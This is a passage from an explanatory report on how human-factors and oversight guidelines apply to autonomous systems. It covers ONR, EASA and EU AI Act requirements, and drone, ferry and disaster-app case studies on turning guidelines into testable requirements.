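The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves more to its inspectors' judgement. ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025) is a guide for inspectors who assess the displays, alarms and controls of nuclear sites. ONR published the sixth issue in May 2025 and plans to review it in May 2028. ONR describes the guide as "not intended to be a detailed design guide", and the guide prescribes no particular method of assessment. Most of the advice comes in lists that open with "Inspectors may consider whether".

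Binding duties lie behind that phrase, so a site operator could easily read too little into it. The operator's nuclear site licence requires it to make arrangements for managing safety, including preparing and reviewing safety cases. Health and safety regulations require it to assess risks and adapt work to the individual. It must also reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means it can stop only where the money, time or trouble a further measure would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's guide helps inspectors decide whether the operator has shown that it has done this for its interfaces.

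Guidelines connect to the duty through "relevant good practice", the existing standards and methods that ONR accepts as a benchmark. ONR includes NUREG-0700 among these, so the American guideline can influence British control rooms even though it is not binding in the United States. But ONR warns that foreign standards may follow conventions that conflict with British ones. Operators may also write their own standards if they can show that these match good practice.

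ONR expects operators to declare and justify the standards they have used, and to provide evidence in the safety case that the design meets them. A voluntary standard thus becomes part of the operator's own argument for safety, and that argument is incomplete if the operator later abandons the standard without explanation.

American reviewers can begin with a guideline and look for departures from it. ONR inspectors start with the human actions that the safety case depends on, and check whether the interface lets people perform them reliably. If an operator must close a valve by hand within ten minutes of an alarm, an inspector may look for an analysis of the task, a trial under realistic conditions and evidence that the team fixed and retested whatever went wrong. Even if the screen complies with every guideline on lettering and colour, the design could still fail because the valve is too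 far away to reach in time.

Both regulators leave the developer to justify a departure. ONR looks for a clear, documented process for settling conflicts, such as those between safety constraints and good ergonomics. For example, an operator that modernises part of a control room may have to choose between copying the old displays, which no longer reflect best practice, and giving staff two sets of conventions to learn. ONR does not prescribe either choice but expects the operator to justify the decision and account for its effects in the safety case.

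The guide's wording is also a poor indication of how binding its advice is. Under "Inspectors may consider whether", ONR states that it is "not acceptable" to test the interface in isolation from the rest of a control centre. ONR introduces the design principles in the appendix on automated and autonomous assistants more firmly, stating that developers "should" apply them. One principle is that a person should start or confirm each action an assistant recommends if the assistant could affect nuclear safety. ONR explicitly prefers this to a system that acts by itself unless somebody vetoes the action in time. Another principle is that users should not have to respond rapidly when the assistant fails.

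An operator that proposed a veto system would not automatically break the law, but it would have to persuade an inspector guided by that principle, which would probably be hard.

For AI, the benchmark can change. ONR considers it impossible to give inspectors definitive guidance while research and experience are developing so fast. It tells them to look for current good practice before each assessment, including practice from transport and medicine. It also suggests checking whether the assumptions behind an operator's early design choices still hold, because good practice may have changed considerably by the time the system is ready. A developer who meets the benchmark at the start of a long project can therefore fall short of it by the end, even if ONR has not changed its guide.

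### Objectives with open means

The clearest voluntary example is a guide from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. Volunteers from industry, government agencies and universities wrote the guide, which covers the evidence that developers of autonomous systems could put in a safety case. According to the Club's leaflet *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, the 2020 edition has 45 objectives in three frameworks, which deal with the AI's computations, the architecture around the AI and the complete machine. The Club published a later version in 2022.

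The guide discusses how each objective contributes to safety and gives examples of approaches that would meet it fully or partly. One objective is that developers acquire and control their data appropriately. A ferry company could work towards it by recording the canal in all seasons, and a hospital by checking that its records include enough elderly patients. The Club recommends the guide but cannot impose it, and expects users to "rely on their own knowledge, skill and judgement". This is a drawback for inexperienced developers, because the word "appropriately" helps only people who already have some idea of what to avoid. The guide also concentrates on AI and machine learning, so a team would need other sources for the layout of a control room or the workload of its operator.

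The objectives in EASA's concept paper on machine learning come from a regulator. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Each objective describes what "the applicant should" do. One is to design the system so that it can indicate the level of confidence in its output. The applicant may base this on actual measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. Another is to record enough data to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user. For some objectives, EASA adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept. For the recording objective, these include starting the recording automatically before or when the AI begins to operate.

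The human factors chapter covers subjects including explanations for users, teamwork between people and AI, interface styles, human error, workload and failures. EASA wants an explanation to be understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. To meet the same objective, a pilot with a few seconds to decide will need a very different display from a maintenance engineer with an afternoon.

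EASA says Issue 02 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Its practical weight also varies with the user. For a cockpit, its objectives add to an existing specification that requires designers to prevent crew errors as far as possible and to help crews manage those that still occur. For air traffic control, EASA found no existing requirement to consider human factors in equipment design, although a safety assessment must consider the people a change affects.

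In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. The blogger mefby reports in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) that EASA now groups the human factors material under the name "human-centred design" and has kept its caveat about definitive guidance. The proposal also describes two ways of overseeing highly automated systems. In one, a person intervenes remotely when the system raises an alert. In the other, a separate technical system takes over the monitoring, which stretches the usual meaning of human oversight a good deal.

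Issue 03 was still a proposal in September, when EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities about its approach. EASA advised them to consider its themes together, not as separate checklists, and offered questions for early talks with applicants. One was whether the role expected of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Some of these objectives may soon gain regulatory force. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for specific aviation domains. An applicant who treats the concept paper as only advice could have to redesign a system partway through its approval.

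### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is law, but it too sets an aim and leaves much of the method open. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, meaning the organisations that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

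The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation that will use the system, or do both. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
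- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border control uses.

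Article 26 of the Act places a separate duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The provider cannot meet its own duty by assuming that the deployer will find an attentive employee. A well-designed stop button is also of little use if the deployer assigns oversight to someone who lacks the authority to press it.

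Several of the abilities listed in Article 14 match demands from the human factors literature, but the text contains no figures for response times or for how many systems one person may watch. The provision on excessive reliance is the weakest, since Endsley's account of how people anchor on a system's recommendation suggests that awareness of the tendency may not be enough to prevent it. The safe state also depends on the machine. A sorting machine can stop, but a machine that holds a patient or a heavy load may become more dangerous if it does.

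Article 14 does not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for example, is a stand-alone system. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

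EU legislators cited delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and compliance-checking procedures among their reasons for amending the Act. Providers had a binding objective but lacked the voluntary standards meant to help them meet it, and an open objective can be hard to apply when nobody has yet agreed on acceptable means.

Article 14 does not apply directly to many autonomous machines. For aircraft, road vehicles and marine equipment, the Act works mainly through each sector's own rules, which lawmakers must align with its requirements. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same group. The European Commission now has to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation itself (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Robot manufacturers will therefore find the substance of Article 14 in that regulation.

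The purpose that a provider declares can largely determine whether AI inside another product counts as a safety component. Under the amended Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but software that only shortens the wait for a lift would not.

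## Why treat a guideline as a question and not as a rule?

Where no law or contract makes a guideline binding, developers can either adopt it as written and check the design against it, or treat it as a question and investigate what, if anything, it means for their system. People who wrote guidelines for military computers and airliner cockpits were already recommending something close to the second approach in the 1980s and early 1990s.

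### Where the idea comes from

*Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (Smith and Mosier, 1986) contains 944 guidelines, compiled for the US Air Force, on topics such as entering data and laying out displays. Smith and Mosier did not expect anyone to apply them directly. Their earlier survey, reported in *Application of Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1985), had found that readers considered such guidelines useful but had serious trouble putting them into practice.

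Their remedy was "tailoring". Designers first analyse the users and their tasks. They then pick out the relevant guidelines, decide which of those to apply, and turn each into a specific "design rule" for their own system. For example, to follow the guideline that every display should be uniquely identified, one team might put titles in bold in the centre of the top line, while another might put them in capitals in the upper left corner. Either works as long as everyone on the project does the same. If managers gave the guideline to individual designers without a design rule, each would choose separately and the screens would not match.

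For Smith and Mosier, then, the inquiry produces rules that bind only a single project. Managers enforce them, someone is responsible for granting exceptions, and the team may weight the rules differently to help settle trade-offs.

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report, sets out to "suggest questions that should be answered" before anyone designs an airliner's automation. It starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. A pilot with that responsibility must be in command, must be involved in the operation to command it, and must be informed to be involved. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so the automation has to behave predictably. Because pilots make mistakes too, the automation should monitor the pilot, and each should have information about the other's intent.

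Billings believed that some firm requirements apply to all such aircraft. But the report tempers them because knowledge of human behaviour is imperfect, design involves compromise, and certification imposes its own constraints. Billings expected readers to dispute many of the guidelines and thought that arguing about them would lead to safer automation.

### Guidelines are general and hazards are local

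Whoever writes a general guideline cannot know every system's hazards. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a warning system for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft down. On the DC-9 airliner, the system suppressed its warning for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In July 1994 a DC-9 crashed at Charlotte after it met severe wind shear at 275 feet while its flaps were moving. A guideline that airliners should warn of wind shear would not have exposed the problem, because the DC-9 already had a warning system. Finding the problem required asking when the system would be silent and whether wind shear could strike then.

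*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) offers a method for finding such problems where people work with AI. The person and the machine each cycle through observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds, and failures can arise where the two cycles meet. An engineer who knows this may still not know whether a particular operator will understand a particular warning in time.

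Some hazards, though, are much the same everywhere. Every aircraft can hit the ground, and people tend to trust whatever has worked so far. Billings advised designers to "assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will," and the same advice would suit a ferry operator. Local hazards mean that following a general guideline is not enough, but that doesn't show the guideline should be optional. A regulator could require a wind shear warning and also require the manufacturer to look for the moments when it fails.

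### The evidence comes from other systems

Guidelines are often based on experience with older or different machines, and some are based mainly on judgement. Smith and Mosier acknowledged that only some of the works they cited reported systematic data. They also surveyed people concerned with interface design, most of whom would rather have a complete set of guidelines straight away, including many based on judgement, than a partial set based on research.

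Herrmann and two colleagues tried to make their design guidance more reliable by checking it against real problems. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes how they derived eight heuristics for sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisation and technology depend on one another. They extracted 173 items from 17 papers on sociotechnical design, human-computer interaction, computer-supported teamwork, process design, privacy and job design, and grouped them into 13 categories.

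They then turned to 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as health care, manufacturing and education, and tried to assign the categories to the problems. This let them look for problems that fitted nowhere, categories that overlapped and subjects they had missed. They ended up with eight heuristics, which in plain words are:

- People can see how the work is going and get feedback on it.
- They can vary how they do a task, so that the system keeps developing.
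- They have support for communicating, both about the task and socially.
- They get the information they need without having to hunt for it or memorise it.
- The effort they put in is in balance with the benefit they experience.
- Outside demands, people's skills and the system's features fit together.
- The division of tasks is efficient and lets people pursue a whole goal.
- Technology and other resources support productive work without errors.

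The team called these "heuristics" because information technology changes so quickly that a principle can be only tentatively valid and serves more as a rule of thumb. Their caution was justified, since only one of the 13 cases involved AI. Herrmann later compared the heuristics with 18 papers on human-centred AI and added to their descriptions, for example that people should be able to interrupt an automated process temporarily and take control.

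However, all eight heuristics survived that revision, which suggests that guidance can outlast the technology it came from. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) argues that it generally does, because guidelines about interaction reflect the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever the agent's internal design. Gawron likewise urges developers of autonomous aircraft to apply the lessons of twentieth-century automation to avoid repeating old mistakes.

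How well guidance transfers probably depends on its content. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* draws on Billings's framework for power plants, partly because pilots had made errors when they did not fully understand what their automation was doing. Plant operators could easily make the same kind of error. But Billings derived the other principles from the pilot's command, which US regulations confer, and defined human-centred automation to exclude fully autonomous machines. A developer planning a ferry with nobody aboard can't simply copy the cockpit's division of authority.

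Questions also tend to carry over to other systems better than answers do. In 1977 Edwards, whose work Gawron reports, listed seven questions for designers of automated aircraft. One was whether pilots fly less well when an equipment failure suddenly puts them back in control. Another was what happens to their skills when they rarely fly by hand. Both questions apply to someone who supervises ferries from an office, but a handover time measured in a 1970s airliner would be of little use to that person's employer.

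### Guidelines conflict

Even sound guidelines can be impossible to follow all at once. In the literature on human-centred AI, Herrmann found that some guidelines recommend offering users varied outputs, because any one output may be imperfect and users can judge which to choose, while others demand accurate and correct output. Herrmann traces the conflict to two attitudes, one that developers must make AI produce appropriate results every time, and the other that AI is fallible and people need ways of coping with that.

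How many options the software should offer depends on the task. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter may welcome three drafts. A nurse who asks for the correct dose of a drug should not have to choose between three figures, but does need to know if the software is unsure.

Billings arranged several desirable attributes of automation in opposing pairs. More flexible automation suits a wider range of pilots but is harder to understand. More information can help a pilot check the automation, but each addition makes it more likely that the pilot will miss something or that an item will be wrong. The "dark cockpit" approach greatly reduces clutter by keeping indicators off while everything is normal, but an indicator may also be off because it has failed.

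A rule-maker could settle such conflicts by ranking the guidelines. Billings partly did this when he insisted that designers must not sacrifice comprehensibility for flexibility. Sometimes a better design reduces the conflict. Automation that stops pilots from exceeding an aircraft's limits can prevent accidents, but it can also stop them from doing what is necessary in an emergency. In one incident, the crew of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Billings favoured "soft" limits, which resist the pilot but can be overridden.

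Conflict between guidelines is therefore a good reason to distrust any single ranking for all systems, as the letter and the drug dose show. It is a weaker argument against rules within one system, because the developer knows the task and can decide which guideline takes priority, then make that decision a rule for the project.

### Meeting the list can replace thinking about the system

A design team that has to satisfy a checklist may concentrate on satisfying it. Something similar has happened to pilots. Aircraft manufacturers installed warnings of an incorrect take-off configuration as a backup in case crews missed a step in their checks. According to Billings, crews came to treat such devices as the main defence after years of dependable service. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently had not checked the configuration, and the warning systems failed to alert them. A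 design team could come to depend on a checklist in the same way, but this is only an analogy, and cockpit accidents are poor evidence of how design teams behave.

Lists also help people remember. Billings linked serious accidents to crews failing to carry out checklists, and suggested electronic checklists that would remind pilots of unfinished items. But the same report cites research suggesting that automated checklists may make pilots less alert to faults in the aircraft.

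A team in a hurry can write "considered, not applicable" beside forty prompts as thoughtlessly as it can tick forty boxes. The designer's experience seems to matter more than whether a guideline is treated as a question or a rule. Smith and Mosier observed that an experienced designer might do well without guidelines, and an inexperienced one might do badly even with them. The fear of box-ticking is therefore the weakest of the four arguments for prompts.

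### The case for fixed rules

The most practical objection to prompts is that developers under cost pressure will drop anything optional. Smith and Mosier accepted that tight budgets and deadlines may force designers to apply only the most important guidelines. In a 1976 paper that Gawron summarises, Edwards named six problems with the design of aircraft automation, including commercial competition and the tendency to automate whatever could be automated, whether or not it was desirable. A prompt can make it easier for a manager who is short of money to drop a guideline, because the manager can always answer that it does not apply.

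Aviation also provides evidence that a mandate can work. Ground proximity warning systems alert a crew that is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Airlines began to install them in 1975, and Congress made them compulsory in the United States. Accidents of this kind then fell sharply, and Billings judged the requirement largely successful in preventing most of them in countries that had it. There was also some evidence that near misses had replaced the accidents, as one would expect if the warnings were reaching crews in time. Other improvements may have contributed, but a guideline that only asked airlines to consider terrain warnings would probably not have done as well.

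Supporters of prompts can reply that this mandate dealt with a hazard common to all airliners, and that engineers could test the device. Even then, the rule did not guarantee a good design. Early systems gave false alarms, and Billings reports "tragic results" when crews mistrusted genuine ones. Somebody still had to find the right sensitivity, because raising it would have produced more false alarms and lowering it would have caused the system to miss more real dangers.

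Supporters can also point out that developers can be required to answer the question. Smith and Mosier wanted customers to impose the process of making design rules rather than the rules themselves. A contract could oblige the developer to draw up rules for its system and submit them for review. In American nuclear practice, applicants must similarly record and justify their departures from guidelines. Such requirements make it harder to drop a guideline without explanation, but they depend on a reviewer with the time and knowledge to reject a lazy answer. A regulator that is short of money may not have such a reviewer.

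An inspector can check a developer's answer to a guideline's question, which addresses the objection that the question itself cannot be checked. Smith and Mosier agreed that managers can enforce only specifically worded rules, but a developer's answer can be specific. For example, suppose a developer asks how a remote operator will learn that a thruster has failed, and decides on an alarm within two seconds. The inspector can ask for the reasoning, then switch off a thruster and time the alarm. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* gives a similar answer to critics who find principles too vague to guide technical work. It argues that principles can help evaluators decide what to measure and can become targets for audits and benchmarks.

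This reply only partly succeeds. Timing the alarm is easy, but it is harder to judge whether two seconds is soon enough, or whether the team overlooked a more important question. A fixed rule sets the figure once, so that an inspector with modest expertise can treat two companies alike. It also keeps arrangements the same from place to place. Firefighters who may board any of several ferries would benefit from finding the same emergency release on each, even if every developer could justify a slightly better design.

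### Does the need for an emergency stop vary?

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) shows that even a rule requiring an emergency stop is less simple than it looks. The rule seems safe because someone may have to stop a machine quickly, whatever it does. The need seems so constant that inquiring into it would waste time.

A full stop can interrupt work at great cost and require an awkward restart, so people tend to avoid pressing the stop button and let the process run, sometimes finding unofficial ways around the problem. Turning a system off can also create a new hazard. Some lorries have an assistant that brakes to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off where cars join. They occasionally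 forget to switch it on again and so lose its protection.

Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. The assistant then resumes and signals that it has done so. If drivers press the button at every slip road, the developer should change the assistant's settings. The proposal is based on analysis and examples, and Herrmann notes that no empirical study had yet derived requirements for such controls.

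A worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine still needs an emergency stop. But a driver annoyed by needless braking needs to interrupt the system temporarily, which Herrmann presents as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run. These examples show that a rule requiring only a stop button could leave people without the control they need most often.

Herrmann also warned in the earlier paper that stopping an autonomous process completely can be risky, especially if some of the people involved don't know about it. The need to prevent harm quickly hardly varies, but the right action depends on the machine, as does the safe state in Article 14. On the ferry Estelle, cutting every thruster would protect a swimmer beside the hull but leave the ferry drifting with its passengers aboard.

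### When to use a rule and when to use a prompt

These arguments suggest that the case for treating a guideline as a rule is stronger when the evidence for it is stable or a test of it gives a clear result, and weaker when the settings where it applies vary widely, which favours treating it as a question.

The possibility of severe harm is a reason not to rely on the developer's goodwill, but it also makes a badly fitting rule more dangerous. It therefore supports placing a binding requirement on the developer, and the other features help to decide whether that requirement should be to follow a fixed rule or to give a documented answer to a question.

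| Guideline | Evidence | Possible harm | Testing | Variation between settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce it when the automation stops controlling the machine | Aircraft accidents and incidents over decades | Severe | Easy: disconnect it and time the alarm | Small |
| Provide an emergency stop | Clear need, but little research on alternatives to a full stop | Severe | Easy for the button, harder for the state it leads to | Small in the need, large in the safe state |
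| Offer the user several outputs | Tentative | Anything from trivial to severe | Hard without trials with users | Large |

The guideline on announcing a loss of control would work well as a fixed rule. Billings held that control automation should never fail silently, because an autopilot can stop working without immediately changing a stable aircraft's flight, so for a while nobody is in control and nothing looks wrong. Billings left open whether to announce a partial failure when back-up systems are still working. The answer may depend on how much back-up remains, so a rule could cover complete loss of control and leave partial failures to the developer's analysis.

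A rule can require an emergency stop that lets a person end dangerous movement quickly, and it can specify what the control looks like and where it is placed. The developer should still have to work out which state is safe, who must know that the machine has stopped, and whether a temporary interruption would serve people better in everyday use.

The guideline on offering several outputs works best as a question, because the answer depends on how much time the operator has. If a section of canal an hour ahead is closed, a route planner could usefully show a ferry operator three ways round it. Collision-avoidance software with five seconds left should probably propose one manoeuvre, or simply carry it out. For cases in between, the developer needs trials to find out when operators no longer have time to choose.

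## How does a guideline become a requirement that can be tested?

Before a developer can test a ferry against advice such as "keep the operator informed", somebody has to find out what this particular operator needs to know, how soon and why. The work usually involves six steps:

1. Choose the guidelines that could matter for the system.
2. Question the people who do the work.
3. Decide whether each guideline applies, and to which tasks.
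4. Write a requirement with a result that someone can measure.
5. Test it, preferably with the people who will use the system.
6. Record where the requirement came from.

The 2018 guide to human-machine teaming by McDermott and colleagues at MITRE and the US Air Force Research Laboratory is most detailed on the first four steps. It is meant for human factors specialists who already know how to interview experts.

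### Choosing among ten themes

In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) sifted 76 papers on automation, trust and robots, summarised 39 of them and sorted the advice into ten themes. The table pairs each theme with a shortened question from the 2018 guide.

| Theme | Aim | Sample question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and how it reached its results | When were you confused about what your system was doing? |
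| Predictability | People can tell what it will do next | What is critical to know about what might happen next? |
| Directing attention | It points out important changes in time, without needless interruptions | When did you miss something because it didn't stand out? |
| Exploring the solution space | People can compare distinct plans and try out changes | When did you need past information to decide what to do? |
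| Adaptability | People and machine have several ways to deal with the unexpected | When did you have to improvise? |
| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override it | When things change, what must you understand to redirect the machine? |
| Calibrated trust | People know when to rely on it and when to check it | In what conditions is your system usually unreliable? |
| Common ground | People and machine share up-to-date goals and assumptions | What would worry you if a newcomer took over your job? |
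| Information presentation | People can take in what they need quickly | When do you wish you had heard about new information? |
| Design process | Developers involve users and try designs in realistic scenarios | None, because this advice doesn't vary by field |

An interview covering every theme would be too long, so in their 2017 paper McDermott and colleagues propose choosing three to five. A theme deserves attention if it comes up throughout the work, is hard to get right or is critical to success. Observability and directability matter more when the automation moves something physical, such as a telescope, than when it only works on data, because people may have to see the machine's effects and intervene. For an Army planning tool, the team chose six themes.

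Narrowing the list saves time, but it can exclude a problem before anyone has had a chance to mention it. The 2018 guide also lets a team that is short of time write requirements only for the themes that came up most often in the interviews, or for those the team expects to have the greatest effect. For safety, expected effect is a better criterion than number of mentions, because people talk about what happens every week, and a failure that happens once in five years may come up once or not at all. Choosing themes by number of mentions could easily leave out recovery from failure, and Mavridou and colleagues found few provisions on it in their later sources.

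### Questioning the people who do the work

McDermott and colleagues plan for 90-minute interviews with at least three to five people in each role. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore need at least nine interviews.

In the first half-hour, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks what the person's main tasks are and which are mentally hardest. The interviewer also asks how the person uses the present automation, and listens for differences from what its designers intended. If there is time, the person recalls a difficult incident, such as one with poor communications or too much to do. The remaining hour is for questions like those in the table. People tend to give general answers, so the interviewer keeps asking for particular occasions. Two especially productive questions are what the person would want a robot teammate to do for them and what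 they would not want it to do.

The guide also advises interviewers to reassure people that the automation will not replace them. An interviewer would struggle to say this honestly to a ferry operator whose employer wants one person ashore to watch several ferries. An operator who doubts the promise may also say less about how the job really works.

The team then sorts the statements by theme, usually assigning each to no more than two or three themes, and keeps enough context for each statement to make sense. One person's answer, "Yes, it takes into account the terrain", is useless without the question, which was about how the planning tool calculates travel times.

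### From a creek bed to a requirement

Directability is an example of how the rest of the method works. In interviews about the Army planning tool, one person wanted to be able to override the tool's analysis using the intelligence officer's expertise. For example, a dry creek bed on the route might be impassable after three days of rain.

This matches the guide's general requirement that operators must be able to redirect the machine when they have information its algorithms lack. To adapt it, the developer works out which tasks people may need to redirect and writes a requirement for each. For the creek bed, the requirement might read, "When a planner marks a stretch of ground as impassable, the tool shall show a route that avoids it within 30 seconds." The wording and the figure are invented, but a tester could give planners a map, tell them about the rain and time the result. The real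 figure would depend on how long planners have when such news arrives, so the interviewer should ask about that too.

In an example about an autonomous telescope, McDermott and colleagues derive two specific requirements from a similar general one: the operator can change the telescope's scan pattern, and can redirect the system if it starts to close the dome. A tester can answer yes or no to both, but the dome requirement has no time limit, so a telescope that responded only when the dome was nearly shut might still pass. The dome may also be closing because of rain, so whether the operator should be able to stop it is a matter for hazard analysis.

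The guide also lets teams write "user stories", which state who wants something, what they want and why. In one, a planner wants forecasts of fuel use, with their uncertainty, to plan resupply. The reason helps the developer build something useful, but a tester still doesn't know how accurate the forecasts must be, so a team that stops at user stories has not finished the fourth step.

Some of the general requirements contradict each other, because McDermott and colleagues never intended them all for the same system. In simple cases from the 2017 paper, a requirement about perceiving distant surroundings may be irrelevant to a commander's virtual assistant, and one about "what if" analysis may be irrelevant to a small autonomous vehicle. The work on drones shows that other cases need more thought.

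### Several drones and a human supervisor

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, wrote 17 "probing questions" for missions in which people supervise several drones. They were developing a system called DroneResponse with emergency services, for tasks such as searching a river for someone in the water. The questions cover four subjects:

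- Information: what people and drones need to know, and when and how they share it.
- Commands: when a person should step in, what triggers this and how the drone should respond.
- Explanations: when a drone must explain itself, what it should include and what might lead the person to overrule it.
- Autonomy: what a drone may decide alone, how safety, ethics, regulations or trust limit this, how people raise or lower its autonomy, and what extra support they then need.

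When a drone's battery runs low while it is tracking a victim, it flies home by default, but first it requests a replacement from the other drones. The developers identified this situation by asking where drones make decisions for themselves. Further questions showed that each drone needs the others' locations and that a replacement needs permission to track. The developers also asked when a person should step in, and learned that responders wanted to be able to overrule the choice of replacement for any reason. The drone that the responder picks must then take over the tracking. The researchers turned these answers into a diagram of who knows and decides what, and a step-by-step sequence of events.

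The same questions can have a different answer for another mission. In discussions with the US Navy about people overboard, the group considered drones that float. If such a drone finds someone and no other help is near, it should stay until its power runs out, then land on the water and act as a beacon. A guideline that drones return home before their batteries run out would suit most missions, but following it here could make the rescuers lose the victim's position.

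Agrawal and colleagues also applied the questions to fires in buildings, but they worked out the answers from earlier brainstorming sessions with firefighters. This shows that the questions can organise what people have already said, which is easier than drawing out new answers in a live interview. The method produced diagrams but no measurable limits.

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, supplies some limits. It treats an operator's spoken command, gesture or button press as a request. Its eleven requirements follow a fixed sentence pattern, "when something happens, a named part of the system shall do something". In the paper's example settings, "go right" moves the drone at most one metre, and the drone must stay within five metres of a reference point. Before the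 drone moves, the software checks the ground, the other drones and its confidence that it has understood the command. If the move would be unsafe, the drone shortens it or refuses.

A tester could check the one-metre limit with a tape measure. But several of the eleven requirements refer to a "configured" minimum, such as the clearance from terrain, so the tester also needs that drone's settings. So far the researchers have tried the system only in the laboratory, with a simple simulated drone.

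The refusal conflicts with one of MITRE's general requirements, that automation must not hinder operators who judge it necessary to exceed normal operating limits. That freedom let the airliner crew in Billings's example avoid a collision. But a drone operator on the ground may misjudge how close the drone is to a hillside, so a refusal could prevent a crash. A developer has to ask whether the operator or the automation can detect the danger better, and the answer may change with distance, weather or the quality of the drone's map.

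### Finding problems that people don't mention

People in interviews can report only what they have experienced or can imagine. In August 2026, members of the drone group presented a way to look for other problems before a system enters service. *MOMUx*, by Olesk, Russell Bernal and Cleland-Huang, describes a realistic simulation in which several operators supervise a swarm of drones together. The researchers combine several kinds of data about the operators into a timeline of the mission, then look for short events in which someone lost track of the situation or the team failed to coordinate.

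They studied 12 teams and found 35 such events, which they distilled into 24 requirements, some new and some clarifying existing ones. The method adds evidence of what people do under pressure, and it covers coordination between operators, whereas the 2020 questions concentrate on how people deal with drones. Designers can also test a change to the design by running the scenario again and checking whether the same breakdown occurs. But a simulation can reveal only the breakdowns that its scenarios provoke, so designers who never simulate a lost radio link won't learn how operators cope with one.

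Developers can also examine a prototype to find missing requirements. In July 2017, MITRE tried out questions based on its themes by applying them to a command system for unmanned vehicles. The system sometimes started a prepared manoeuvre by itself. The manoeuvre simply appeared in a list, and the operator had to find out why. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. MITRE had put the questions in a questionnaire, but people's answers became shorter and less useful as they worked through it, so McDermott and colleagues recommend asking the questions in an interview.

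### Tests of a disaster warning app

In *Human-Centred Requirements Engineering for Critical Systems*, Madugalla, Dong and colleagues (2025) went from guidelines to tests with people, although their system is not autonomous. They designed a phone app that warns Australians about bushfires and helps them prepare, but leaves the decisions to them.

To write requirements for an app, one team began with 62 guidelines on designing software for older people, people with little digital experience, rural residents and colour-blind people. The team relied on published work, much of it from studies that had involved such users, and did not interview these groups at the start. They split guidelines that combined several ideas. For example, "reduce short-term memory load" became separate requirements for consistent navigation, unambiguous icons and step-by-step instructions. Of the 67 resulting requirements,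 17 describe what the app does and 50 describe qualities such as ease of use.

Some of the 67 are easy to measure. Menus may have at most two levels, and the contrast between text and background should be at least 4.5 to 1. Madugalla and colleagues explain that such figures make testing possible and are not fixed design rules. The word "unambiguous", applied to icons, still needs a measure, such as the share of users who can tell what each icon means. In the tests, one person mistook the blue dot marking the user's position for the nearest town.

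The researchers tested a clickable mock-up in two ways. Six people, two of them over 70 and four from rural areas, answered interview questions while using it. Eight others worked through tasks while playing an assigned character, two for each of the four groups. Those playing a colour-blind user could use a simulator. Role-playing can reveal some problems, but it is a weak substitute for recruiting people who are colour-blind or have little digital experience.

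| Result | Requirements | Share of 67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addressed in the tests | 56 | 84% |
| Received positive evidence | 47 | 70% |
| Of these, fully supported | 21 | 31% |
| Of these, partly supported | 26 | 39% |
| Not evaluated | 11 | 16% |

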